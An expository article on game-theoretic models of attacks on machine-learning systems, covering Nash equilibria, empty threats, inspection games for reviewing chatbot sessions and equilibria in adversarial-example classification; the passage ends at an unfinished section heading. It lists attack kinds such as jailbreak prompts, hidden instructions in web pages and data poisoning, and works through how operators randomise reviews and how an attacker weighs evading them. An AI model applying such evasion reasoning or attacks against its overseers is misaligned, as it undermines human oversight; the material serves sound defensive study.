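# Nash equilibrium, commitment and trembling-hand perfection in the analysis of attacks on AI systems

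## An attack on an AI system described as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have applied it to attacks on machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. A spammer words messages to get past the filter he expects, and the filter's designer anticipates the spammer's tricks, so each must consider what the other is likely to do. Three ideas from game theory apply directly to such contests. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Commitment, a central subject of the economist Thomas Schelling's work, means binding oneself to a course of action visibly and in advance. Trembling-hand perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced,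 is a test of whether an equilibrium survives when players occasionally make a move by mistake.

The attacker is whoever tries to make an AI system fail or misbehave, and the defender is whoever builds, trains or runs it. An attacker has several quite different things he can try:

- He can alter an input so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, puts it in the wrong one.
- He can write a prompt that gets a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to produce an answer that its safeguards should block.
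- He can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a document and wait for a language model to read them while it works for somebody else.
- He can poison training data, slipping in examples from which the system will learn the wrong behaviour.
- He can steal a model, either to use it or to rehearse other attacks on the copy.
- He can sabotage a whole AI project, as a rival company or a hostile state might.

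Vassilev, a researcher at the US standards agency NIST, says in presentation slides that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough to induce failures. A system's attack surface is all the inputs and actions through which someone could attack it, and a language model that accepts any text has a very large one. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. A game theorist has to specify similar things before writing any equations.

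### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game is a formal description of who the players are, what each can do, what each knows, and how much each likes every possible outcome. A player's strategy is a plan that specifies a move for every situation where they might have to act, including situations that never come up.

A pure strategy uses no chance. A mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random, with fixed probabilities. An operator who reviews every fifth conversation on a chatbot is playing a pure strategy, and an attacker can learn the pattern. If the operator instead gives each conversation a one-in-five chance of review, the strategy is mixed. The operator reviews just as many conversations on average, but the attacker can't predict which ones.

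Payoffs are numbers for how much a player likes an outcome. They can reflect embarrassment or a prison sentence as well as money, and they include the player's attitude to risk. When chance is involved, each player weights the payoffs by their probabilities and compares the averages. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, compare payoffs to degrees on a temperature scale, because an analyst can multiply all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the preferences they represent. For the same reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, nobody can compare payoffs between players. If a company loses 10 and an attacker gains 4, this does not mean that the company minds the loss more than the attacker enjoys the gain.

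A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The defender's best response therefore depends on what the attacker wants, and models differ on this. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Security researchers often assume this because it lets the defender prepare for the worst case. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, consider the assumption too pessimistic for most attackers, who have goals of their own. A spammer, for example, wants to sell something, so he gains nothing from a message that passes the filter but is too disguised to persuade anyone. He also gains nothing when the filter discards a legitimate message, although this harms the defender. Games in which gains and losses need not cancel are called general-sum games. Dritsoula and colleagues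 solve their general-sum game by showing that it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, so the difference between the two types can be smaller than it looks.

### Moves in sequence, and an empty threat

Two players move simultaneously when each chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one acts days earlier. They move in sequence when the later player can see what the earlier one did. A defender can turn a simultaneous game into a sequential one by committing to a move first and showing the attacker that it has done so. This may help or hurt the defender.

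Game theorists draw a sequential game as a tree and solve it from the end, a method called backward induction. Suppose a company runs a public language model and announces that it will shut down the whole service if anyone attacks it. The attacker moves first. If he stays out, both sides get 0. If he attacks, the company sees the attack and can either shut down the service or repair the fault and carry on. If it shuts down, the company gets −50 and the attacker gets −1, because he uses the service too. If it repairs the fault, the company gets −5 and the attacker gets 3.

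This game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning pairs of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In one, the attacker attacks and the company repairs. In the other, the company plans to shut down after an attack, and the attacker believes it and stays out. He has no reason to attack, because attacking would bring him −1 instead of 0. The company has no reason to change its plan, because it never has to carry the plan out while he stays out, so the plan doesn't lower its payoff.

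But once an attack has happened, a company that cares only about these numbers will compare 50 with 5 and repair. The attacker can work that out beforehand, so the threat to shut down is what game theorists call an empty threat and should not deter him.

The equilibrium path consists of the moves players make when both follow their equilibrium strategies. When the attacker stays out, the company's reaction to an attack lies off that path. Nash equilibrium does not require that reaction to be a best response, so the threat can be part of an equilibrium. Selten's remedy was subgame perfection. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, provided the players know how they got there. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain best responses in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the example, only the pair "attack, then repair"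 meets this condition.

In Selten's story, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, a chain store has branches in twenty towns and one potential competitor in each. If a competitor opens a shop, the chain earns more in that town by tolerating it than by starting a price war, although it would earn most if the shop never opened. The threat of a price war is therefore empty in the last town and, by backward induction, in every earlier one. Many people find this hard to accept, since a chain that fought early might well frighten off the remaining competitors. A company that faces one attacker after another is in a similar position, and the conclusion that its threats are empty depends heavily on the assumption that everybody reasons backwards from a known end.

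Subgame perfection also cannot rule out any Nash equilibria in a game where both sides move at once, because such a game contains no smaller game to test. Trembling-hand perfection, which Selten introduced later, can rule out equilibria in some of these games.

### From spam filters to language models

Researchers who study attacks on learning systems usually trace their game models to *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper on spam by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues. Early spam filters worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers adjusted the filters by hand, and spammers found new tricks. Spam was therefore changing in response to the filters, and Dalvi and colleagues observed that existing methods for data that drift over time did not allow the drift to depend on the classifier.

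The game has two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from each message it sorts correctly and loses from each error, and measuring a feature of a message may also reduce its payoff. Adversary can alter only the malicious messages. Each change reduces its payoff, and it gains when a malicious message passes as innocent.

The filter adds up the evidence from each feature and flags a message when the total exceeds a threshold. Adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the message down to the threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over. Replacing one word removes 2 points at a cost of 1, replacing another removes 1 point at a cost of 1, and rewriting the subject line removes 3 points at a cost of 3. Adversary replaces the two words, for a total cost of 2, if getting through is worth more than 2, and otherwise leaves the message unchanged.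 Classifier then responds with a filter designed on the assumption that Adversary has made this calculation. In experiments on spam, this filter could greatly outperform one trained in the ordinary way.

Dalvi and colleagues stopped after that one round of best responses because the game is generally far too large to solve for an equilibrium, and because they thought it highly unrealistic to assume that the opponent plays optimally. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible messages and 2 to the power of 1,024 ways of sorting them, each of which is a separate pure strategy. Dalvi and colleagues did prove that an equilibrium exists, and that a computer can find it in reasonable time, for a special case in which every alteration of a message either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the existence and form of equilibria in the general game as an open question. In *When Should You Defend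 Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) wrongly describe the 2004 game as solved for a Nash equilibrium. Dritsoula and colleagues correctly say that each player in it adapts only once.

Later work relaxed one assumption after another. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called such an assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, asked whether the back-and-forth between attacker and defender has an equilibrium. Dritsoula and colleagues showed how to compute every Nash equilibrium of a game in which the defender does not know whether the other player is an attacker or an ordinary user.

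The drawbacks of defence became harder to ignore when attention moved to neural networks. Attackers can make a network misread a picture with changes that are often too small for a person to see, and Samsinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that every countermeasure proposed up to then also made networks worse on ordinary pictures. In one set of results they cite, training a network to resist altered pictures cut its accuracy on unaltered ones from 95.2% to 87.3%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the undefended network does better overall as long as fewer than about 17% of the pictures come from an attacker. In their game, therefore, attacking and defending each reduce the player's own payoff, and the attacker can choose not to attack. The 17% figure comes from one network and one attack, so I would not rely on it, but how much defence is worthwhile still depends on how often attackers attack,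 which in turn depends on the defence.

In more recent games, both players are language models trained against each other. One learns to write prompts that draw out forbidden answers, and the other learns to refuse those prompts. Each move is a whole text, so nobody can list all the strategies or solve the game exactly.

### The inspection game

A much smaller game, the inspection game, isolates one problem that the large ones share: how a defender should allocate limited attention. An inspector with limited resources has to check whether someone follows rules that they have a reason to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these games to the arms-control problems of the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax audits, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security among the applications.

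In the version for AI, an operator runs a language model and chooses whether to review a user's session. The attacker either attempts misuse or stays out. Reviewing lowers the operator's payoff by 1. A misuse attempt lowers it by 10 if the operator does not review the session, and has no effect on it otherwise. The attacker gets 4 if he attempts misuse and the operator does not review the session, −4 if the operator does, and 0 if he stays out. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the operator's payoff first and the attacker's second.

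| | Attacker attempts misuse | Attacker stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reviews | −1, −4 | −1, 0 |
| Operator does not review | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

The game is general-sum. A review of a harmless session, for instance, costs the operator 1 and benefits nobody.

No cell of the table is stable. If the operator reviews and the attacker attempts misuse, the attacker would do better to stay out, getting 0 instead of −4. If he stays out, the operator would do better not to review, since reviewing loses it 1. If it does not review, the attacker can gain 4 by making an attempt. And if he makes an attempt, the operator would do better to review, losing 1 instead of 10, which returns them to the first cell. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the same argument for inspection games in general, and *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) finds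 the same cycle of best responses between an inspector and a citizen who may commit a crime.

The circle depends much more on the order of the payoffs than on their exact size. Turocy and von Stengel find the same circle in a game where a software vendor checks whether a customer complies with the licence, and a customer caught cheating loses 90. The circle disappears if a review costs more than 10, because the operator then never reviews, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker always attempts an attack.

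The more sessions the operator reviews at random, the lower the attacker's average payoff. If the operator reviews 20% of sessions, an attempt brings the attacker 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 on average, so he goes ahead. At 70% the average is −1.6 and he stays out, but the operator is then tempted to review less.

The four-cell table leaves out most of what a security team would want to know. It doesn't include ordinary users. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the defender faces an attacker with some probability and a normal user otherwise, and false alarms reduce the defender's payoff, whereas the operator here loses the same 1 whoever is in the session. The table also doesn't distinguish between a bored teenager, a criminal and a foreign intelligence service, although each would have different payoffs and the operator may not know which one it faces.

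The game represents the attacker's preferences with two payoffs, 4 and −4, and the −4 for a failed attack is the more doubtful. Dritsoula and colleagues describe malware in an app store that has already earned its owner money by the time the store removes it. Samsinger and colleagues expect that attackers will often lose almost nothing when an attack fails. If the −4 becomes 0, the players' best responses no longer go in a circle, because the attacker loses nothing by trying every time and the operator's best response is then to review every session. An anonymous user with a free account may be close to that case.

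Security researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know a system's internals, from black-box attackers, who see only its replies. The attacker in the table knows all the payoffs but cannot tell whether the operator will review his session. The operator's reviews never fail in this game, which is an optimistic assumption. *Inspection and crime prevention* sets the probability that an inspection catches the violator below one.

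Finally, the table describes a single session, but real attackers come back. von Stengel analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. The violator sees each inspection as it happens, while the inspector learns of a violation only if he inspects in that period. Once the inspections have run out, the violator can act freely. Until then both sides randomise, and the inspector's equilibrium probability of inspecting depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, given the ratio of penalty to reward. He does not need to know how many violations he has missed. With three periods left, one inspection, and a penalty as large as the reward, he should inspect now with probability one quarter, whether the violator plans one violation or two. The game ends when a violation is detected. This suits arms control, where a known violator comes under much tighter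 surveillance, but it suits a chatbot less well if a banned user can open another account the same day.

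## Nash equilibrium between attacker and classifier

The inspection game has no stable cell, but it does have an equilibrium once both sides choose at random. Finding it requires an exact definition. Let s be a strategy of the defender and r a strategy of the attacker, each pure or mixed, and let D(s, r) and A(s, r) be their expected payoffs. The pair (s*, r*) is a Nash equilibrium if

- D(s*, r*) ≥ D(s, r*) for every strategy s that the defender could choose, and
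- A(s*, r*) ≥ A(s*, r) for every strategy r that the attacker could choose.

In a Nash equilibrium between attacker and classifier, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, though both might gain by changing together. Adding a strategy to those available to either player can destroy an equilibrium or create one, and most of the apparent contradictions in the research on classifiers come from differences in which strategies are allowed.

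Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies. An attacker who can shift every pixel of a picture by any small amount has infinitely many pure strategies, so Nash's proof does not apply to the game between this attacker and a classifier.

### Solving the inspection game

Let p be the probability that the attacker attempts misuse and q the probability that the operator reviews the session. Reviewing gives the operator −1 whatever the attacker does, and not reviewing gives it −10p on average. The operator should therefore always review if p is above 0.1 and never review if p is below 0.1. It is willing to mix only at p = 0.1. The attacker gets 0 by staying out and 4(1 − q) − 4q = 4 − 8q by making an attempt, so he is willing to mix only at q = 0.5.

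In equilibrium, the attacker attempts misuse with probability 0.1 and the operator reviews with probability 0.5. The operator's payoff is −1 and the attacker's is 0. Misuse succeeds in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of sessions. There is no other equilibrium, because at any other value of p or q the best responses cycle again.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. Suppose a review costs the operator c, the operator loses L from a missed attempt, and the attacker gains g from a success and loses f when caught. Then the attacker makes an attempt with probability p = c/L and the operator reviews with probability q = g/(g + f), so the operator's losses do not affect its own review rate. This is because a player mixes only when indifferent between its options, and the opponent's mix makes it indifferent.

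Punishing attackers more harshly therefore does not reduce attacks in equilibrium. If the attacker's loss when caught rises from 4 to 12, the operator's review rate falls from one half to one quarter and the attempt rate stays at 0.1. Misuse then succeeds in 7.5% of sessions instead of 5%. The operator's payoff stays at −1 because the savings from fewer reviews exactly offset the added losses from successful misuse. Halving the cost of a review, by contrast, halves both the attempt rate and the operator's loss.

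Samsinger and colleagues find the same pattern when the defender chooses between an ordinary network and a hardened one. If the two cost the same to run, the share of pictures attacked in the mixed equilibrium equals the hardened network's loss of accuracy on clean pictures, divided by the sum of that loss and its gain in accuracy on attacked ones. The defender is indifferent between the networks at this share, so the 17% threshold from the paper's example is also the predicted share of pictures attacked. The prediction holds only if the attacker's costs are in the range where he is willing to mix, and Samsinger and colleagues expect them to be too low for that.

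In the mixed equilibrium the operator reviews half the sessions, although any review rate would give it −1 as long as the attacker attempts misuse with probability 0.1. The rate still matters because the attacker would not keep to 0.1 for long if he noticed that it was lower. The operator can also guarantee itself −1, the same as its equilibrium payoff, by reviewing every session, and then it doesn't have to predict anything about the attacker. If it reviews half the sessions and he attempts misuse every time, it gets −5.5. The equilibrium is a prediction about two players who understand each other's payoffs, and I don't think it is good advice for an operator who is unsure about the attacker's.

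### The minimax theorem and two attack routes

In a zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies do come with a guarantee. Let L(s, r) be the defender's expected loss, which is also the attacker's expected gain. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both sides have finitely many pure strategies, then

min over s of max over r of L(s, r) = max over r of min over s of L(s, r) = V,

where s and r range over mixed strategies. On the left, the defender picks a mix first and the attacker responds to it. On the right, the attacker picks first. The minimax theorem states that the order makes no difference. The number V is the value of the game. The defender has a mix that loses at most V on average whatever the attacker does, the attacker has a mix that gains at least V whatever the defender does, and two such mixes form a Nash equilibrium.

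Suppose an attacker can reach a system by two routes, one worth 3 to him and the other worth 1, and the defender can guard only one of them. An attack on a guarded route achieves nothing. The table gives the defender's loss.

| | Defender guards first route | Defender guards second route |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes first route | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker takes second route | 1 | 0 |

A defender who always guards the same route guards the first, where a successful attack would lose him 3. The attacker then takes the second, and the defender loses 1. If the defender instead guards the first route with probability g, his expected loss is 3(1 − g) when the attacker takes the first route and g when the attacker takes the second. The two are equal at g = 3/4, where the expected loss is 0.75. The attacker can guarantee the same expected loss by taking the first route with probability 1/4. He mostly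 takes the less valuable route because the other is usually guarded. If the first route were worth 9 instead of 3, he would take it with probability 1/10.

Randomizing cuts the defender's expected loss by a quarter without adding a guard. The defender can publish the 3/4 probability if the attacker cannot see each draw before choosing a route (an attacker who can try repeatedly is playing a different game). But the defender now sometimes loses 3, which could not happen when it always guarded the first route. If it could not survive that loss, the table should give the loss a value larger than 3.

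If both players use only pure strategies, a defender who sees the attacker's route before moving loses 0, while one who has to move first loses 1. Mathematicians call this difference a duality gap, and allowing mixed strategies closes it.

Irving Glicksberg extended the theorem in 1950 to infinitely many strategies, provided the strategy sets are compact (roughly, bounded and including their edges) and the payoff changes continuously. *DUEL* (2026), a method in which one model sets visual reasoning problems and another solves them, uses his result to prove that an equilibrium exists. Classification error does not change continuously, because moving a picture slightly across a classifier's boundary can change the loss from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore had to determine separately whether attacks on classifiers have equilibria.

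### Small changes to an input

In the standard version of this game, nature draws an input x with its correct label y from some distribution. The attacker replaces x with an input x′ at most a distance ε away, and he wins if the classifier h gives x′ the wrong label. The defender's adversarial risk is its expected loss against the best such attack:

R(h) = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ],

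where the term in curly brackets counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In words, R(h) is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted alteration produces an error.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies this game with two labels. The defender can pick any one classifier that labels inputs by the sign of a continuous function. The attacker picks a rule for each label that moves every input with that label by at most ε. Both classes can occur anywhere in the input space. Pinot and colleagues point out that the game can have a trivial equilibrium if moving inputs is free. For example, if the two classes are bell curves on a line and the attacker pushes every input as far as possible towards the boundary, the shifted curves still cross at the same place, so the defender has no reason to move the boundary.

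They considered such an attacker unrealistic because he alters inputs even when he gains nothing by it, so they subtracted a penalty from his payoff for either the share of inputs he moves or the average distance he moves them. They proved that with any such penalty the game has no pure equilibrium. The attacker now moves only the inputs he can get across the boundary. The strip they came from then holds only inputs of the other class, which were already misclassified, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip. The old attack is then no longer the attacker's best response, and the best responses cycle as they do in the inspection game.

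An attack designed to work on every classifier is therefore always worse than one tailored to the classifier in use. There may still be a best single classifier. In the two-route game, for example, guarding the first route is the best pure defence, although that game has no pure equilibrium either. The lack of a pure equilibrium implies that a defender who knew the attack could always improve on its choice of classifier.

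Pinot and colleagues also proved that, for any single classifier in the penalised game, some mixture of two does better. The defender uses the original classifier with a high probability α, and otherwise uses the best response to the optimal attack on it. Attacks that fool only the second classifier succeed too rarely to be worth the penalty, and attacks that fool only the first now sometimes fail. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a mixture built on this idea labelled 55% of attacked pictures correctly, against 42% for a single network trained on attacked pictures. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that later work found existing mixtures of this kind more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed, but the theorem does not depend on the CIFAR-10 figures.

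Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) answered the question for the version without a penalty. The defender chooses a probability distribution over a given family of classifiers, such as all networks of a certain design, and the attacker may move each input at random within distance ε. The duality gap is zero if the loss is bounded and meets a mild condition on its discontinuities, which ordinary classification error does for networks with continuous activation functions. The attacker then always has an optimal strategy. The defender can get as close to the value of the game as it likes but may not reach it exactly, so Meunier and colleagues refer to approximate mixed equilibria.

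In their example, half the inputs have the label −1 and lie at 0 on a line. The other half have the label +1 and lie at −1 or 1, equally often. The attacker can move any input by at most 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, the other only to the right of 1/2. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, because the attacker can make it misclassify every input. Choosing between the classifiers by a fair coin toss lowers the risk to 3/4. The attacker can still move all the +1 inputs to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong, but moving a −1 input left or right fools only one of them. The attacker should also toss a coin to choose the direction for the −1 inputs, since a defender who knew they always moved right could use the first classifier and cut the risk to 1/2.

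### Two games with pure equilibria

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) studies a game in which the classifier is fixed and the defender tries to repair the input before it is classified. The attacker and defender simultaneously choose shifts to add to the input, each of length at most ε. The attacker can choose a different shift for each input, but the defender doesn't know the original input, so it has to apply the same shift to all of them or draw one at random. The attacker wins if the total shift changes the label.

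The main assumption is that the decision boundary is locally linear, meaning that no input lies within 2ε of a bend. Whether an attack on an input succeeds then depends only on how far the attacker's and defender's shifts together move the input towards the boundary. The attacker's best move is always to push straight at the boundary with the full budget, as an existing attack called the Fast Gradient Method does. Because this attack is best against every defence, the players cannot enter a cycle of best responses. The defender looks for the shift that protects the largest share of inputs against this attack. If several shifts tie for best, it can choose among them at random, which is a form of randomized smoothing. The defender always wins if the best shift protects every input, and the attacker always wins if no shift protects any.

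Pal and Vidal note that the defender does not need to randomise in this case, because always using one of the best shifts does equally well. Their smoothing also differs from the usual kind, which adds noise equally in all directions regardless of the classifier's shape. On pairs of handwritten digits, the equilibrium attack reduced a network's accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3% by their approximate measure, and the equilibrium defence raised it to 71.2%.

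*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) also describes a game with a pure equilibrium. The defender chooses the weights of a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and answers with the sign of the sum. The defender's loss is a standard smooth substitute for the error count, plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. Each feature has its own μ and averages μ for one label and −μ for the other, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if the absolute value of μ is at most ε, because the attacker can then erase or reverse the difference between the two labels' averages.

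In equilibrium, the defender gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. The attacker shifts the robust features by the full ε but shifts each non-robust feature only by μ, which brings its average to zero for both labels. A larger shift would let the defender use the feature again with its sign reversed. For example, if μ is 0.01 and the attacker shifts the feature by 0.02, the averages for the two labels swap. Training that alternates between the attacker and the defender can repeat these reversals forever. Balcan and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in their game and that all equilibria have the same classifier.

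Ignoring non-robust features can greatly reduce accuracy on unattacked inputs. In one experiment, the data had a single robust feature, which agreed with the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features that together predicted the label almost perfectly. The robust classifier, which ignored the non-robust features, was right on 70% of inputs, whether or not they were attacked.

In this equilibrium the attacker alters features that the defender ignores. Balcan and colleagues identify this as the difference from Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker never makes a pointless change. The attacker loses nothing by altering these features, and doing so keeps the defender from using them. If alterations carried even a tiny penalty, he would leave the features alone, the defender would give them weight again, and he would resume the attack. Pinot and colleagues call the equilibrium without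 a penalty pathological, but I would call it fragile instead.

### When one fixed classifier is enough

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the game with two labels has a pure equilibrium if the defender may assign any region of the input space to the first label and the rest to the second. This seems to contradict the work of Pinot and colleagues and Meunier and colleagues, which seems to make a strong case for random classifiers, but the strategy sets differ.

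| | Defender chooses | Attacker chooses | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | One classifier with a continuous score | Shifts of up to ε, at a cost | None in pure strategies |
| Meunier and colleagues | A random draw from a given family of classifiers | Random shifts of up to ε, free | Mixed, at least approximately |
| Pal and Vidal | One shift for all inputs, fixed or random | Shifts of up to ε, free | Pure |
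| Balcan and colleagues | Weights of a linear classifier | Shifts of each feature by up to ε, free | Pure |
| Pydi and Jog | Any region of inputs | Shifts of up to ε, free | Pure |

Pinot and colleagues allow nearly as many classifiers as Pydi and Jog do, so the main difference between those two results is whether the attacker is penalized. Meunier and colleagues differ from Pydi and Jog in which classifiers the defender can use. In the example with three points on a line, the coin toss looked good only because the defender had just two classifiers to choose from. If the defender could also use a classifier that always answers −1, its risk would be 1/2, lower than the coin toss's 3/4, because it is wrong on exactly the +1 half of the inputs and no attack can make it worse.

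The 1/2 is also the best any classifier can do there, because the attacker can move every input to 0, where no classifier can tell the labels apart. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, showed that the same argument holds in general for two labels. If two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. The lowest risk any algorithm can achieve depends on how much of one class the attacker can pair with the other in this way.

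In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) set out to reconcile the two sides. They showed that a mixture has an advantage when the attacker can fool each of several classifiers separately but cannot fool all of them with the same alteration. They call the size of this effect the matching penny gap, after a children's game with the same structure. The risk of a mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. In the three-point example, the two classifiers have an average risk of 1. The gap is 1/2 for the inputs at 0, which make up half the data, and zero for the others, so the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

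They also proved that with two labels, for every random classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. A random classifier answers +1 with some probability at each point. Each threshold between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers +1 wherever that probability exceeds the threshold, and −1 elsewhere. The random classifier's risk is the average of these classifiers' risks over all thresholds, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the average. In the three-point example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier with risk 1, and thresholds from 1/2 up give the classifier that always answers −1, with risk 1/2. The average is 3/4, which is the random classifier's risk.

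However, the thresholded classifier may not belong to the family the defender started with. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in a plane, where no straight line achieves a risk below 1/3 but an even mixture of two lines achieves 1/4. Thresholding the mixture produces a region with a corner, which cannot be the boundary of a single straight-line classifier. If a family already contains every union and intersection of its members' regions, mixing its members does not improve on the best single one. Real networks of a fixed size lie somewhere between straight lines and such a family, and nobody knows how much mixing them could reduce the risk.

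The argument fails with three or more labels because thresholds for different labels do not combine into one consistent classifier. Take three inputs with different labels at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2ε. The attacker can move any two of them to the midpoint between them, but cannot move all three to the same point. A deterministic classifier must assign a single label to each midpoint. At most one of the three inputs can be classified correctly at both of its midpoints, so the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two labels at each midpoint with equal probability has a risk of 1/2.

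Recent work has found such cases beyond the triangle example. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed several data distributions on which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identified three conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a robust classifier for three classes that follows the same rule as the one in the triangle example: at each point it gives equal probability to every class that the attacker could have brought there. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) includes a proof that, at a single altered input, there is no duality gap when the defender chooses probabilities for the labels. These results don't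 establish how often real image datasets have the structure that makes randomising useful.

A random classifier can also be inconvenient, since it may give the same person two different answers for the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) partly solves this for classifiers that add noise to the input. If the defender draws enough noise samples in advance and keeps them fixed, the resulting deterministic classifier very probably has nearly the same kind of guarantee.

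### How far the assumptions hold

All these results assume that both sides know which alterations the attacker can make. The distance ε stands in for "too small for a person to notice", but Pinot and colleagues concede that it is hard to determine which changes to a picture are really unnoticeable. A small enough shift is unnoticeable, but so are many changes that are larger by this measure, such as a slight rotation. If the attacker has options outside the assumed set, the value of the game is only a lower limit on what he can achieve. Even within the set, researchers disagree about what counts as an error. The definition used above compares the classifier's answer with the original label, so even a perfect classifier has a positive risk whenever an alteration can turn one thing into another. Pydi and Jog list other definitions that avoid this.

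For language models there is no agreed measure of distance between prompts, since one added word can reverse the meaning of a request. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) replaces the fixed distance limit with a penalty on the attacking model, which grows as its rewritten prompts become less like those of a reference model. The penalty makes the game mathematically tractable, but it would describe a human attacker only if he also preferred to avoid unusual prompts, and I see little reason why he would.

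The defender must also know the distribution of the data, though samples can partly replace this knowledge. Pal and Vidal estimate the best shift from n examples and prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of (log n)/n. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.21 for 100 examples and 0.03 for 10,000. However, the examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet in use, and that distribution changes. Even small changes can matter a lot. An attack can move two inputs with different labels to the same point if they are exactly 2ε apart, but not if they are even slightly further apart. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* gives a sequence of distributions for which the best achievable risk is always 1/3, although it is different for the distribution they converge to. A defender can therefore estimate the data distribution almost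 perfectly and still be far wrong about the risk.

The assumption that the attacker's and defender's payoffs are opposed is less restrictive than it seems. For example, Pinot and colleagues count the attacker's penalty as a gain for the defender, although a company earns nothing when an attacker incurs it. For any given attack, the penalty is the same whichever classifier the defender chooses, so it does not affect the defender's best response. The game in which only the attacker bears the penalty therefore has the same equilibria. More generally, a defence that minimises the worst-case loss keeps its guarantee whatever the attacker wants.

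The best defence changes when the game includes the attacker's own aims. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the defender must randomise, and only among rules that flag behaviour when the attacker's reward from it exceeds some threshold. The attacker imitates normal users, but only in the patterns of behaviour that reward him most. A standard classifier would generally not look like this, because its designer chose the form of its boundary without considering what the attacker wants.

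Unlimited computation is the least realistic of the four assumptions. Adversarial risk is defined using a maximum over all permitted alterations, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues add that attacking a random classifier efficiently is not straightforward either. A real attacker may therefore do worse than the theory allows, but a defender who tests a system with a weak attack will overestimate the system's robustness.

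*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) shrinks the game by restricting both sides to a list of known attacks and defences. It tabulates how each attack fares against each defence and solves the table by linear programming, a standard method that is fast enough for this purpose. The resulting mixed strategies are a true equilibrium of the restricted game, but they guarantee nothing against attacks outside the list, which attackers have a strong incentive to find.

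The other way is to keep the infinite game and assume that its payoffs meet certain mathematical conditions. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that a best defence exists against an attacker who sees the defence before attacking, provided the set of possible models is compact. To prove that a Nash equilibrium exists, the paper also assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters. This is often true of linear models but generally not of neural networks. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* avoids the problem by working with the probabilities that the models assign to texts instead of the networks' weights. *DUEL* allows mixtures over weights, so its equilibrium may be a probability distribution over many networks, whereas a company normally trains and deploys just one.

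## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

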